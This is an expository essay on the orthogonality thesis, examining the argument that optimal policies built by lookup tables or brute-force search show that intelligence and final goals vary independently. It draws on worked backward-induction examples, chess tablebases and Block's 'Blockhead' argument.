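# Lookup tables, brute-force search and the argument that intelligence and goals are independent

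## The orthogonality thesis and the argument from possible agents

The orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence can in principle go with more or less any final goal. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, named the thesis and gave it its standard wording in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012): "Intelligence and final goals are orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary."

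A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake. Most people want money mainly for what it buys, so for them money is an instrumental goal. John Danaher, on his blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2014), remarked that Bostrom never quite defines the term, and explained final goals as the ones that everything else an agent does serves. In Bostrom's deliberately odd examples, an artificial intelligence's only final goal might be to count the grains of sand on Boracay, an island in the Philippines, to calculate decimal places of pi for ever, or to bring about as many paperclips as possible wherever its influence could reach. Bostrom explains that these aims may seem absurd for a clever being because people judge from a tiny sample of minds, in which even Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill are very similar compared with the full range of possible minds.

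Häggström (2021) found the orthogonality thesis implicit in a 2008 work by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, and treated the thesis as a premise in the argument that advanced AI threatens human survival. If the thesis is true, we cannot tell from a machine's high intelligence whether its goals are good.

One argument for the orthogonality thesis starts from the premise that for any goal there is a best way to act. A machine could in principle act that way by looking up its responses in a giant table, or by working through the consequences of every option and choosing the best. Such a machine would be extremely good at reaching its goal, whatever the goal is. The argument succeeds only if the machine is intelligent and the goal is really its own.

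### Agents, environments and utility functions

In AI research, an agent is anything that takes in information about its surroundings, called its environment, and acts on them. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, in *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of their standard AI textbook, give the example of a vacuum cleaner whose environment is two squares, A and B. The cleaner senses which square it is on and whether that square is dirty, and it can move left, move right, suck or do nothing. One simple rule for it is to suck if the square is dirty and otherwise move to the other square.

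We could write that rule as a table, with every sequence of observations the cleaner might have made in the left column and its response to each in the right. The response to "A, clean" would be "move right", and the response to "A, clean, then A, dirty" would be "suck". A complete rule, with a response for every possible sequence of observations, is a policy. Russell and Norvig distinguish it from the agent program, the machinery that produces the responses. A three-line program and a very long table can give the cleaner the same policy. Much of the dispute over the existence argument is about whether that difference in machinery matters.

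A utility function gives every possible course of events a number, higher for what the goal favours. For the paperclip goal, the number could be the count of paperclips ever made. Since outcomes are uncertain, one compares policies by expected utility, the average of these numbers weighted by how probable each outcome is. A policy is optimal for a given goal and environment if no other policy has higher expected utility, so changing either the goal or the environment can change which policy is optimal. Suppose the cleaner earns a point for each clean square at each of 1,000 moments, and clean squares stay clean. Then the suck-or-move rule is optimal. If the cleaner also loses a point for every movement, the same rule does badly, because the cleaner keeps moving between two clean squares until time runs out.

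By intelligence Bostrom means "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general", which he distinguishes from richer ideas of rationality. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about all his future pains except those that fall on a Tuesday, and who will therefore accept agony next Tuesday to avoid a slight ache on Wednesday. Parfit argued that this preference is irrational. Bostrom takes no side, because he needs only the claim that the man could plan superbly. Yudkowsky argues in *Orthogonality Thesis*, a page on the online reference site Arbital, that defining "intelligence" to exclude paperclip maximisers would not make them any less powerful.

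The thesis also does not depend on David Hume's view that beliefs alone never move anyone to act. Hume's view would support the thesis, since it would mean that learning alone could never produce a new final goal. But Bostrom points out that the thesis could still be true if some beliefs do motivate action, provided that an agent can have other desires strong enough to override them.

### How much the thesis claims

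The strength of the orthogonality thesis depends on what "possible agents" covers. In its weakest form, the thesis is about logical possibility, so a brilliant agent whose goal is to count grains of sand is possible if its description contains no contradiction. Bostrom's formulation is of this kind. He pictures a graph with intelligence on one axis and goals on the other, where each point represents a logically possible agent, with a few exceptions. A system with very low intelligence may lack the memory to hold a complicated goal, and an intelligent mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. He adds in a footnote that none of this makes it easy in practice to give a superintelligent agent a chosen goal.

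Physical possibility also requires that the laws of nature and the resources of the universe permit the agent. A lookup table for chess involves no contradiction, but nobody will ever build one, because Russell and Norvig estimate that it would need at least 10^150 entries and the observable universe has fewer than 10^80 atoms. Stuart Armstrong's *General Purpose Intelligence*, which defends a narrower version of the thesis, therefore takes the levels of possibility one at a time. It begins with ideal agents that have no limits on resources, moves to agents that could exist in the real world (partly by imagining an ideal agent that designs a realistic one), and only then considers what humans could build.

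Yudkowsky's page adds a claim about efficiency. The weak form of the thesis is that some possible agent pursues paperclips, because making paperclips is a manageable task. The strong form is that such an agent need not be twisted, complicated or inefficient, and that pursuing the goal adds no difficulty beyond that of the goal itself. Yudkowsky imagines aliens who pay a fortune for every paperclip. People would have no special trouble working out how to make a great many, and they would still remember to eat and do whatever research helped. He argues that if humans can do this reasoning for pay, a machine can do it because paperclips are its final goal.

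The strong form could be false. A machine might be able to keep this final goal only by never noticing how pointless paperclips are, and that blind spot might damage its reasoning elsewhere. The hired paperclip-maker would then outperform the one that wants paperclips for their own sake. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Strong Orthogonality Thesis*, argue against the strong form differently, using the example of an agent that rewrites its own goal. Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, treats their case as one of the exceptional situations in which an agent's present goal gives it a reason to adopt a different one.

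Both of Yudkowsky's forms of the thesis require only one suitable agent for each goal. Some designs cannot hold some goals. AIXI-tl, a computable relative of Marcus Hutter's ideal agent AIXI, can care only about its own sensory data, such as a reward signal, and Yudkowsky does not count that against the thesis. The thesis also does not cover which agents are likely. *A Tale of 2.5 Orthogonality Theses*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticizes readers for inferring "probable" from "possible", and even concluding that intelligence and goals are statistically unrelated, when Bostrom's and Armstrong's arguments support only possibility.

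That complaint seems right, and it also limits what some critics can show. According to *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026), for example, what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive, so evolved intelligence always comes with values. This may well be true of animals, but to refute a claim about possible agents, a critic would have to show that no mind could be otherwise. As Dung argues, the critic must show that some problem-solving abilities require particular final goals.

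### Three premises

The existence argument is aimed at the modest end of this range. It has three premises.

1. For every goal there is an optimal policy.
2. Whatever follows an optimal policy is highly intelligent.
3. Whatever follows the optimal policy for a goal has that goal as its final goal.

By premise 1, any goal has an optimal policy, and some possible machine follows that policy, if only by looking up each response in a table. By premise 2 that machine is highly intelligent, and by premise 3 the goal is its own. So for every goal there is a possible highly intelligent agent that has it. Armstrong's version uses ideal agents such as AIXI, which maximises whatever reward signal its designer gives it. He also suggests a supercomputer outside the universe that calculates the future and advises an obedient helper inside the universe. Without further argument, both the table version and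 Armstrong's show only that such agents are logically possible, because the possible machines include ones too large to fit in a universe like ours.

Premise 1 holds largely by construction, but Premise 2 is too strong. The two-square vacuum cleaner follows an optimal policy, yet nobody would call it highly intelligent. Impossible goals are also counterexamples. One of Yudkowsky's examples is the goal of making the number of apples on a table both even and odd. Every policy fails equally at that, so even sitting still is optimal. Premise 2 therefore needs to be restricted to demanding goals in rich and varied environments.

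Armstrong's definition of intelligence includes that restriction. He defines an artificial intelligence as an algorithm that "demonstrates an ability to achieve goals in varied and general situations". The test is whether the agent achieves its goals, "not whether its inner process matches up with a particular definition" of intelligence. Armstrong thereby takes a side on premise 2. If performance across many situations is all that counts, a machine that performs perfectly by table lookup is as intelligent as anything could be. Ned Block's thought experiment about a machine that holds sensible conversations by table lookup alone challenges this view.

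Armstrong, however, says that "efficiency" would be a better word than "intelligence", and defines it as the ability to solve problems well with limited knowledge and resources. A table with more entries than there are atoms in the universe does not work with limited resources. So whether the table counts as intelligent on Armstrong's account depends on whether one stresses performance or limited resources.

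Armstrong also concedes that the thesis is false if taken literally, and he excludes two sorts of goal. The first sort refers to the agent's own intelligence, either directly ("I want to be much less efficient!") or indirectly, as when an agent wants to impress people who want it to be less efficient. An agent with the direct version might start out clever but would not stay clever, and it is hard to see how it became clever in the first place. Häggström's *Challenges to the Omohundro-Bostrom framework for AI motivations* (2019) discusses self-referential goals as one of four possible weak points in the theory. Armstrong also excludes goals that are too complex to use. If describing the goal takes five planets' worth of material, or if the agent needs twenty years each time it checks what its goal is, the agent cannot function as an intelligent being on any reasonable scale.

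This second exclusion is hard to reconcile with allowing the lookup table as an agent. The chess table alone would need far more than five planets' worth of material, and if size rules out a goal, it is unclear why it does not also rule out an agent.

Premise 3 depends on what it takes to have a goal. Bostrom suggests that motivations may belong to an agent only if they are "functionally integrated" with the way the agent makes decisions. Armstrong again goes by behaviour, and says an agent has a goal if it reaches similar outcomes from very different starting positions. If it ends up making ice cream whatever the circumstances, making ice cream is one of its goals. He calls this definition informal and the question "very tricky".

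Premise 3 is worthless if the standard for having a goal is too loose. In *Superintelligence 9*, an online reading group's discussion of Bostrom's later book, one participant noted that even the Unix program "cat", which prints files, fits a utility function that assigns 1 if the program outputs what its code makes it output and 0 otherwise. If that were enough for having a goal, every program would have one, and we would learn nothing from finding that the lookup table has one too.

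### Why the giant table is the hardest case

Unlike the table, a machine that uses exhaustive search calculates what would follow from each available option, scores the results with its utility function and chooses the best. This is very inefficient, but the machine does predict and plan in a recognisable way, and its goal is a component that an engineer could find and replace.

The table-driven machine has nothing like this inside. It adds the latest observation to its record, finds the matching row and produces the response written there. Bostrom defines intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning, and the machine does none of these when it runs, yet no machine that does them could get better results. This is the hardest case for premise 2 because the machine performs perfectly without any visible thinking.

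Premise 3 is no stronger. The table for the paperclip goal lists observations and actions, and it need not contain a paperclip count or any ranking of outcomes. Russell and Norvig make a similar point about their cleaner, a rational program that "has no idea what its utility function is". They also observe that a taxi program with an explicit destination will drive somewhere new once someone changes the destination, whereas a taxi that runs on fixed rules needs new rules throughout. Turning a paperclip table into a sand-counting table could likewise mean rewriting nearly every row. The table contains no goal that could be changed while the intelligence stayed the same, which is awkward for a thesis that the two vary separately. A defender can reply that the thesis requires only that both tables be possible, and on Yudkowsky's reading that reply is correct.

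Alfred Harwood's *Ruling Out Lookup Tables* (2025) is about programs that behave like agents without having an agent's structure, of which lookup tables are a common example. Harwood notes that no finite set of input-output tests can distinguish a lookup table from a program that computes the answers, unless the tester also knows how long the program is. So observing more of a table's behaviour cannot help someone who doubts that it thinks or wants anything. The doubt has to be based on what happens inside the machine or on how much space it takes up.

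## Building an optimal policy for any goal

Premise 1 of the existence argument is that every goal has an optimal policy. We can prove this for an agent that has finitely many possible observations and actions and stops after a fixed number of steps. Such an agent has only finitely many deterministic policies, meaning policies that leave nothing to chance. For a given goal and environment, each of these policies has an expected utility. A finite list of numbers has a largest member, so at least one policy has the highest expected utility. Choosing between policies at random cannot do better, because the resulting expected utility is an average of theirs, and an average is never higher than the largest number in it.

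This shows that an optimal policy exists but gives no sensible way to find it. Backward induction shows that one exists and also gives a way to find it. It starts with the agent's last decision, finds the best action there, and then moves to the decision before it.

### Backward induction

A history is the record, in order, of everything the agent has observed and done. The utility function assigns a number to every complete history, meaning one that runs to the last step. That number can depend on the outcome, the order of events, and whether the agent kept to a rule throughout, so utility functions can represent a wide range of goals. In an early draft of his paper, Armstrong notes that many duty-based moral systems fit this form, with 1 for a history in which the agent always decides correctly and 0 for any other.

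The procedure has three steps.

1. Take every history that ends just before the last action. For each available action, read off the utility of the complete history that results. Choose the action with the highest number, and call that number the value of the history.
2. Go back one decision. Each action available there can lead to several next observations, with known probabilities, and step 1 has already given a value to each of the longer histories. For each action, average those values, weighted by probability. Choose the action with the highest average, which becomes the value of this shorter history.
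3. Repeat until the first decision has an action.

In symbols, V(h) = max over a of Σ P(o | h, a) × V(h, a, o), where h is a history, a is an action, o is the next observation, and P(o | h, a) is the probability of o after h and a. The sum runs over all possible observations.

The policy can be shown to be optimal by working backward from the last decision. No policy can beat V there, because V is already the highest number available. At any earlier decision, if no policy can beat V later on, the agent can expect at most the average V of the histories that might follow its action. The procedure picks the action with the highest such average, so no policy can beat V at this decision either. Repeating this step extends the result back to the first decision. The argument does not depend on what the utility function rewards.

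### Three rounds with a paperclip machine

Suppose a machine works for three rounds. At the start of each round, a sensor shows whether the wire in the feed is good or bad. The two are equally likely each time, whatever happened before. The machine then either runs or upgrades itself. A run on good wire makes 4 paperclips, while a run on bad wire jams and ruins 4 from the existing stock. An upgrade makes no paperclips, but it doubles the number that every later run makes or ruins, to 8 after one upgrade and 16 after two. The goal is to finish with as many paperclips as possible.

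A lookup table for this machine has one row for each possible sequence of observations. There are 2 sequences after one round, 4 after two and 8 after three, for a total of 14 rows. Each row holds one of two actions, so there are 2^14 = 16,384 possible tables, one for each deterministic policy. Backward induction evaluates more cases, because a history also includes the machine's earlier actions. There are 2 histories before the first action, 8 before the second and 32 before the third, or 42 in all.

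We can do the arithmetic without listing all 42, because the paperclips already made add the same amount to both options and so don't affect the choice. In the last round the machine should run on good wire and upgrade on bad wire, though by then the upgrade neither helps nor hurts. Before the sensor shows anything, the last round is therefore worth half of one run, which is 2 paperclips with no upgrade, 4 after one and 8 after two.

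If the machine reaches the second round without upgrading, running on good wire earns 4 now and an expected 2 later, totaling 6. Upgrading earns nothing now and an expected 4 later, so running is better. On bad wire, running loses 4 now and earns an expected 2 later, totaling −2, so upgrading, still worth 4, is better. The better choices average 5 over good and bad wire. If the machine upgraded in the first round, all these numbers double, the choices stay the same and the average is 10.

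Looking ahead matters in the first round. On good wire, running gets 4 paperclips and leaves the machine in a position worth 5, for a total of 9. Upgrading gets none but leaves it in a position worth 10. On bad wire, running totals 1 and upgrading still totals 10. So the machine should upgrade whatever the sensor shows, and it can expect to finish 10 paperclips up. A machine that took 4 paperclips whenever it could would do worse.

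For the opposite goal, to finish with as few paperclips as possible, we reverse the sign of every payoff and repeat the procedure. In the last round, and again in the second, the machine should run on bad wire and upgrade on good wire. In the first round it should upgrade, and its expected result is a net loss of 10 paperclips.

| Observations so far | Most paperclips | Fewest paperclips |
|---|---|---|
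| good, or bad (2 rows) | upgrade | upgrade |
| two rounds, latest wire good (2 rows) | run | upgrade |
| two rounds, latest wire bad (2 rows) | upgrade | run |
| three rounds, latest wire good (4 rows) | run | upgrade |
| three rounds, latest wire bad (4 rows) | upgrade | run |

The two tables differ in 12 of their 14 entries. The two first-round entries agree, because a bigger machine is as useful for ruining paperclips as for making them. We built both tables from the same 42 histories by the same steps. In each case we dropped 28 of the 42 results because they concern histories that the finished policy never reaches, such as those that begin with a run. We needed those results only to find out that the actions leading there were worse.

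### Three machines with one policy

Very different machines can run the policy in the middle column. One stores the 14 rows in a table. All the work went into filling that table, and the program around it is tiny. Pollett (2022), in a lecture for an AI course, writes it in three lines.

Another machine computes its moves instead of storing them. It holds the rules of the game and a rule for scoring a complete history. In each round it goes through every way the game could continue, which means 32 endings in the first round, 8 in the second and 2 in the third. It needs very little memory because it can discard each line of play after scoring it. The goal is a replaceable input. If one line of the program scores a history by counting paperclips, putting a minus sign in front of the count makes the same program ruin them.

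Armstrong distinguishes a utility function that a programmer writes into a machine from one that only describes the preferences the machine already has. He considers the orthogonality thesis trivially true for machines of the first kind, since "we could simply substitute the utility function for whichever one we desired". Neural networks, evolved programs and humans are not built this way, he says, and he argues for the thesis separately in those cases.

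A third machine plans, but takes shortcuts. It ignores the running total of paperclips, as we did above, and treats two histories as the same situation if they agree on the round, the size of a run and the current wire. That leaves 12 situations instead of 42 histories. The saving grows quickly with the length of the game: over 20 rounds there are about 733 billion histories but only 420 situations. A planner that spotted the pattern could follow a one-sentence rule, which is optimal for any game of at least two rounds: upgrade until two rounds are left, then run only on good wire.

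| | Lookup table | Exhaustive search | Planner with shortcuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storage, 3 rounds | 14 rows | rules, scoring rule, current line of play | rules, scoring rule, 12 values |
| Storage, 20 rounds | 2,097,150 rows | the same, with a longer line of play | rules, scoring rule, 420 values |
| Work on the first move of 20 | one lookup | about 550 billion endings | 420 values |
| To change the goal | refill the table | change the scoring rule | change the scoring rule and recheck the shortcuts |

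The last entry in the table matters for the orthogonality thesis. A planner can safely ignore the running total if its goal is to make the most paperclips or the fewest, but not if its goal is to finish exactly 12 paperclips up, because then the right move depends on how many the machine has already made. A planner's shortcuts can be tuned to its goal, so changing the goal may mean redoing part of the planning method. Exhaustive search takes no shortcuts, so the method stays the same when the goal changes. It is the clearest case of a goal that can be changed separately from the machinery, but it is also the slowest, and people disagree about whether such slow, blind calculation counts as intelligence.

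### Endgame tablebases

Chess programmers have built stored policies of this sort for the end of the game, when few pieces remain. An endgame tablebase records the result of perfect play from every position with a given number of pieces, counting the kings. It usually also records the distance to a milestone such as checkmate or the next capture. According to Lichess' *Op1*, a 2026 post on a free chess site, programmers generate the tables backwards from checkmate or known wins. They mark the checkmates, then the positions one move away, and so on.

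This is backward induction with two changes. An opponent replaces chance, so the programmer assumes the reply that is worst for the player instead of averaging over what might happen next. The tables also list positions rather than histories, merging histories that are equivalent from then on, as a planner does. Most tablebases store results and distances, not moves, so a program that plays from one still does a one-move search, trying each legal move and looking up the position it leads to.

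Bojun Guo and Ronald de Man completed the first free set of seven-piece tables in 2018. *7-piece Syzygy tablebases are complete*, by revoof, reports that the tables cover 423,836,835,667,331 positions in 18.4 terabytes, which compression makes possible at about a third of a bit per position. Black can hold out for 1,034 half-moves in the longest of these endings before White makes a winning capture.

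Complete tables still stop at seven pieces. The 2026 post on Lichess announced tables for some eight-piece positions, those in which at least one white pawn and one black pawn block each other on the same file. The tables take up 63 tebibytes (about 69 terabytes). They cover only 1.3% of the 3.8 × 10^16 legal eight-piece positions, but about half of the eight-piece endings that arise in real games. Lichess describes the full set as "not on the horizon". In the forum discussion *disk-based 8-piece TB generator*, Koistinen (2026) estimated that computing White's wins alone would take about three years with 150 large hard disks. De Man replied that this was far too optimistic. He estimated that a full set would need about 2 petabytes (2,000 terabytes) of storage and take many decades to compute on one machine like his own.

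Smaller games fit entirely in a table, so the table can be compared fairly with search. *Strongly Solving 7 × 6 Connect-Four on Consumer Grade Hardware* (2025) describes a complete table for Connect Four that takes up 89.6 gigabytes and took 47 hours to compute on one processor core. The computer scientist John Tromp had earlier stored results only for positions eight moves into the game. From deeper positions, a search program that skips branches that cannot change the result finds the answer in seconds. Both methods give perfect play from every position, so a designer can trade storage against computation almost freely.

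### Changing the goal of a real table

Chess tables can also be built for other goals, most simply by keeping the legal moves and changing only what counts as success. Müller and Haworth (2020), in *Stalemate and 'DTS' depth to stalemate endgame tables*, describe tables by a programmer known as Aloril that treat stalemate as a goal, worth less than checkmate but more than an ordinary draw. (In stalemate, the player to move is not in check but has no legal move.) Both results end the game, so the algorithm that finds forced stalemates is "almost identical" to the one that finds forced mates. For up to five pieces, computing both sets of tables together took less than 40% longer than computing the mate tables alone.

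The stored tables did differ in size. The stalemate tables were about 4% of the size of the mate tables, since only about 2% of the positions can lead to stalemate. The table in the paperclip example stayed at 14 rows because we wrote out every row. Real tables are compressed, and some goals produce much more repetitive answers than others, so their tables shrink more.

Antichess differs from chess in its rules as well as its goal, which is to lose all one's pieces. According to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Losing Chess*, captures are compulsory, the king is an ordinary piece, and there is no check or checkmate. A side can therefore have no king, or several, so many more combinations of pieces are possible. In *Suicide chess tablebases (stalemated player wins)*, a forum thread started by niklasf, de Man counted 5,754 six-piece antichess tables, which take up 385 gigabytes. Ordinary chess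 has 365 six-piece tables, which take up about 150 gigabytes according to *tb*, the syzygy1 page where de Man publishes his generator. The increase comes mostly from the new rules, so it does not show that a perverse goal needs more storage.

The same thread contains a purer example. Antichess players disagree about whether stalemate is a win for the side with fewer pieces or for the stalemated player. De Man wrote that switching his generator from one rule to the other "should be a 1-line change". He also pointed out that stalemate cannot happen in antichess without pawns, so the two sets of tables must be identical for pawnless positions, apart from a label in the file. In those positions the two goals have the same optimal policy, and nobody could tell from the table's moves which goal it was built for.

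Antichess also shows how much searching can lie behind a short stored policy. In 2016 Watkins announced in *Losing Chess* a proof that White wins after opening with the king's pawn (1. e3). The stored proof contains one move for White in each position and every reply for Black, much as the paperclip table keeps only the histories its policy reaches. It has about 863 million positions and compresses to 1.3 gigabytes, with another 400 megabytes of tables for endings with four pieces. To find it, Watkins searched about 10^16 positions, more than ten million times as many. He used rules of thumb to decide which moves to try first, and these sometimes misled him. In one line he spent 14 months on the wrong fifth move, while the winning alternative needed only 2.6 million positions.

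Watkins wanted any forced win. *Antichess* reports a later project with a slightly different goal, which was to find a short forced win that would also survive the rule that 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move make a draw. Against one of Black's defences, Watkins's solution can take 197 moves, while the newer one takes at most 72. Both policies win by force, but only the newer one is any good for a player who must also respect the 50-move rule.

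### A single camera frame

Lookup tables suit board games because there are few possible observations. An agent with n possible observations per step needs n rows for the first step, n² for the second, n³ for the third and so on. With two kinds of wire and three rounds, the total was 14 rows. With a camera as the sensor, the number of rows is unmanageable from the first step.

A camera with a million pixels, each of which can have 256 shades of grey, can produce 256^1,000,000 different frames, a number with about 2.4 million digits. The table needs a row for each of these frames before the agent has done anything, and covering every sequence of two frames would double the number of digits. Even a six-by-six-pixel grey image has more than 10^86 possible versions, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

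Exhaustive search has a similar problem. It doesn't have to store all those rows, but to choose an action it must consider every frame that might come next, and then every frame after that. It runs out of time, whereas the lookup table runs out of matter. The planner does better because most differences between frames are irrelevant to its goal. If the frame shows a coil of wire, the planner may need to extract only whether the wire is good or bad, which reduces the problem to the game with 12 situations. Building the part that extracts this fact is still a hard problem.

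A camera has a finite number of possible frames, so the construction proves premise 1 for an agent with a camera. As with the full chess table, the proof establishes only logical possibility.

### What the construction takes for granted

Backward induction needs the probabilities of the observations, so someone has to specify the environment. The paperclip machine should upgrade in the first round because good wire turns up half the time. If good wire turned up only a quarter of the time, the same calculation would give 6.75 paperclips for running on good wire in the first round and 5.5 for upgrading, so that table entry would change from upgrading to running.

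Chess tables have the same limitation, because they assume an opponent who always finds the best defence. If several moves all lead to a draw, the recorded result doesn't show which is most likely to trick a careless opponent. Tables can also be built for a cooperative opponent. In *Helpmate tablebases*, osick has published tables in which Black helps White to deliver checkmate as quickly as possible. They cover the same kind of position as the ordinary tables and White still wants checkmate, but the values are quite different. For example, a king and two knights cannot normally force checkmate against a lone king, but they can deliver it if the defender cooperates.

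If the environment is unknown, we can put a probability distribution over several environments and run the same procedure on the mixture. Suppose the paperclip machine might have either of the two wire suppliers just described, with even odds. If the first wire it sees is good, the odds of the better supplier rise to two to one. Backward induction accounts for this because the probabilities of later observations depend on the history. The policy learns in the sense that its later actions make proper use of earlier evidence, though the table contains all of these responses from the start. Hutter's AIXI is an extreme version that uses a mixture of every computable environment. Any such policy is optimal only relative to the starting odds, which somebody has to choose.

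An optimal policy may not exist if a task has no last step. Suppose a machine can stop on any day, where stopping on day n is worth 1 − 1/n and never stopping is worth nothing. Whichever day it stops, stopping a day later would have been worth slightly more. This weakens the existence argument only a little, because stopping on day 1,000 is already worth 0.999, and a defender can settle for a policy whose value is as close to 1 as you like. But that reply requires an upper limit on payoffs, and a goal whose payoffs can grow without limit may have no policy that is even nearly the best.

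The construction also leaves out goals about how the agent decides. The utility function assigns numbers to histories of observations and actions, and the three machines of the paperclip example produce the same histories, so they must score equally on any goal that backward induction can handle. The goal of making paperclips by careful thought and never by consulting a table does not fit, because the history does not record how the agent chose its actions. Armstrong excludes a related, self-referential goal, which is to prove a certain mathematical statement about the being one would be if one were more intelligent. The subject of that statement changes whenever the agent improves.

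The same problem arises if the environment reacts to what is inside the machine. Suppose an inspector opens each machine after the first round and scraps any that contains a lookup table. The three machines would follow the same policy while they ran, but one would stop after the first round. Expected utility then depends on the machinery as well as the policy, so a proof that a policy is optimal does not show that every machine with that policy does equally well.

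## Block's argument that a lookup table could behave intelligently without being intelligent

In 1956 Claude Shannon and John McCarthy raised an early version of the problem while discussing Alan Turing's *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). Turing's paper proposes a test in which a judge exchanges typed messages with an unseen person and an unseen machine and tries to work out which is which. Shannon and McCarthy pointed out that a machine could in principle pass by storing a response to every possible input, taking the earlier conversation into account. They wrote that this machine would not fit "our usual intuitive concept of thinking", so a definition of thinking must involve "something relating to the manner in which the machine arrives at its responses" (quoted in McDermott, *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, 2013).

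The philosopher Ned Block turned this remark into a detailed argument in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). He restated it in a later textbook chapter, *The Mind as the Software of the Brain*. There he notes that Stephen White independently thought of the same machine and that Frank Jackson nicknamed it "Blockhead". According to *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), many courses in the philosophy of AI start from Block's position.

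Block's argument challenges premise 2 of the existence argument, that whatever follows an optimal policy is highly intelligent. He describes a machine whose behaviour nobody could fault and concludes that it has no intelligence.

### From a test to a capacity

Block first strengthens the view he wants to refute. In its crudest form, the view defines intelligence as passing Turing's test. This definition makes the test infallible, so nobody could ask whether an intelligent machine had failed it for some unrelated reason. A better version defines intelligence as a disposition to pass, which depends on what the machine would do if tested. A stupid machine that passes once by luck is not a counterexample to this version.

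This version still depends on the judge. A sharp judge might recognise an intelligent machine by its machine-like style and mark it down, and a gullible judge might pass a mindless one. Block's example of a mindless program is ELIZA, which Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in the 1960s to imitate a psychiatrist in about 200 lines of code. It searches what the user types for key words from a ranked list and returns a stock reply. If someone types "My father is afraid of everybody", the program picks "father", because it ranks above "everybody", and asks what else comes to mind about the person's father. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. In a 1991 contest at the Boston Computer Museum, where Block was a referee, five of the ten judges took a version of ELIZA for a human.

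Block therefore drops the judge. He doubts that anyone can define which replies are "sensible" without using mental terms, but assumes for the sake of argument that it can be done. Intelligence is then the disposition to reply sensibly to whatever anyone might type, including things nobody ever does type.

Block's last repair deals with three standard objections to behaviourism, the view that mental states are just dispositions to behave in certain ways. Roderick Chisholm and Peter Geach observed that someone who wants an ice cream will reach for a cone only if they believe it is ice cream and not axle grease, so a definition of the desire has to mention a belief. Hilary Putnam imagined a community of perfect actors who feel pain but never show it. The third objection is that paralysed people can be in pain but unable to act on it.

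All three objections show that something can have a mental state without the matching behaviour. An intelligent machine might likewise play dumb. The reverse case is much harder to imagine, because an actor who feels no pain could fake it perfectly, but it is unclear how something with no intelligence could perfectly fake intelligence. To deal with the machine that plays dumb, Block replaces "disposition" with "capacity", since someone who hides their intelligence or is paralysed still has the capacity to reply sensibly. On this final version, intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly to any sequence of verbal inputs. The standard objections do not refute this version, so Block needs a new counterexample in which something with no intelligence fakes it perfectly.

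### The machine that searches conversations

Only finitely many strings of sentences can be typed in an hour, because there are finitely many keys and people type at a limited speed. Some of these strings read as a conversation in which the second speaker always makes sense. Block calls these "sensible strings" and imagines that a large and clever team, with a very large grant and plenty of time, lists them all. To make the second speaker convincing, the team might give it one personality, such as that of Block's Aunt Bertha, whose nephew has brought her to the keyboard to answer silly questions.

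The machine stores the list. When the judge types a first sentence, the machine finds the strings that begin with it, picks one at random and types that string's second sentence. When the judge replies, the machine finds the strings that begin with those three sentences, picks one and types its fourth sentence. It continues like this until the hour is up.

Block also describes a version that stores a branching tree. The team writes one sensible reply to each possible opening, then one to each thing the judge might type next, and so on. In the textbook chapter, where the aunt is called Bubbles, the stored reply to "Explain general relativity" might be "Ask my nephew, he's the professor." The tree also includes replies to nonsense. For example, Aunt Bubbles can remark that her nephew had warned her about weird messages.

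The tree is a lookup table like the one we built for the paperclip machine. McDermott points out that a row need not include the machine's own earlier replies, because the judge's inputs already determine them.

McDermott, a computer scientist at Yale, adds details that a working version would need. If the judge asks Aunt Bertha to add 347 and 702 and then to divide 40,803 by 203, she should take longer over the division, so each stored reply needs a time for every character. The judges also must not compare their conversations, because the tree would give two judges identical answers to the same questions.

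Block concludes that the machine has "the intelligence of a toaster", or, in the textbook chapter, of a jukebox. The only intelligence it exhibits is that of its programmers. If it makes a clever pun, one of them thought of that pun as a reply to that same conversation. Block compares the machine to a two-way radio, which also gives sensible answers when an intelligent person is at the other end. But the radio has no capacity of its own to answer, because the person has to hear each question first. The machine works even when everyone who wrote its answers is asleep or dead, so by the behaviourist's definition the machine itself has the capacity.

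We can set out the argument in five steps.

1. If intelligence were the capacity to reply sensibly to any verbal input, then nothing could possibly have that capacity and lack intelligence.
2. The conversation-searching machine is logically possible.
3. The machine has the capacity, in any conversation of up to an hour.
4. The machine has no intelligence.
5. So intelligence is not the capacity to reply sensibly.

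Most of the dispute is about step 4. McDermott says that almost everyone who hears the argument agrees with its conclusion, although he rejects it.

### Psychologism and the Martians

Block takes his argument to establish a more general view, which he calls psychologism, that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the information processing that produces it. On this view, two systems could behave the same way in all actual and possible circumstances, yet one could be fully intelligent and the other not intelligent at all.

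The machine described so far need not reply as any real person would, since the team only wrote sensible replies. Block admits this gap in the argument and says the programmers could close it by using a psychological theory of Aunt Bertha to work out exactly what she would say each time. The machine and Aunt Bertha would then give the same replies, but only she would be intelligent.

Psychologism allows that beings whose minds work differently from ours can be intelligent. Block imagines that we meet Martians who behave as we do, trade with us, write for our journals and make films we enjoy. Psychologists from both planets then discover that Martian minds work quite differently. One species might, for instance, reason directly with sentences of ordinary language, while the other first translates them into a logical notation that makes the reasoning simpler. Block thinks it would be crude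 chauvinism to conclude from this that Martians are not intelligent.

Block can accept that Martians who process information differently from us are intelligent while denying that the lookup table is. Psychologism rules out at least the method of looking up prepared answers, but it doesn't require any particular method, and many kinds of processing might be good enough for intelligence. So even if Block is right about the table, a machine that works out its moves in some un-human way could still be intelligent.

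Block says little about what the table lacks. He calls it "richness" of information processing and suggests that it may have something to do with applying general principles of learning and problem solving. He defends this vagueness by arguing that we could reject a definition of life that implied paper clips were alive, even if we had no better definition. That is a fair point, but the comparison works because nobody thinks paper clips are alive. Anyone who is unsure whether the table is intelligent will want to know what richness is before agreeing that the table has none.

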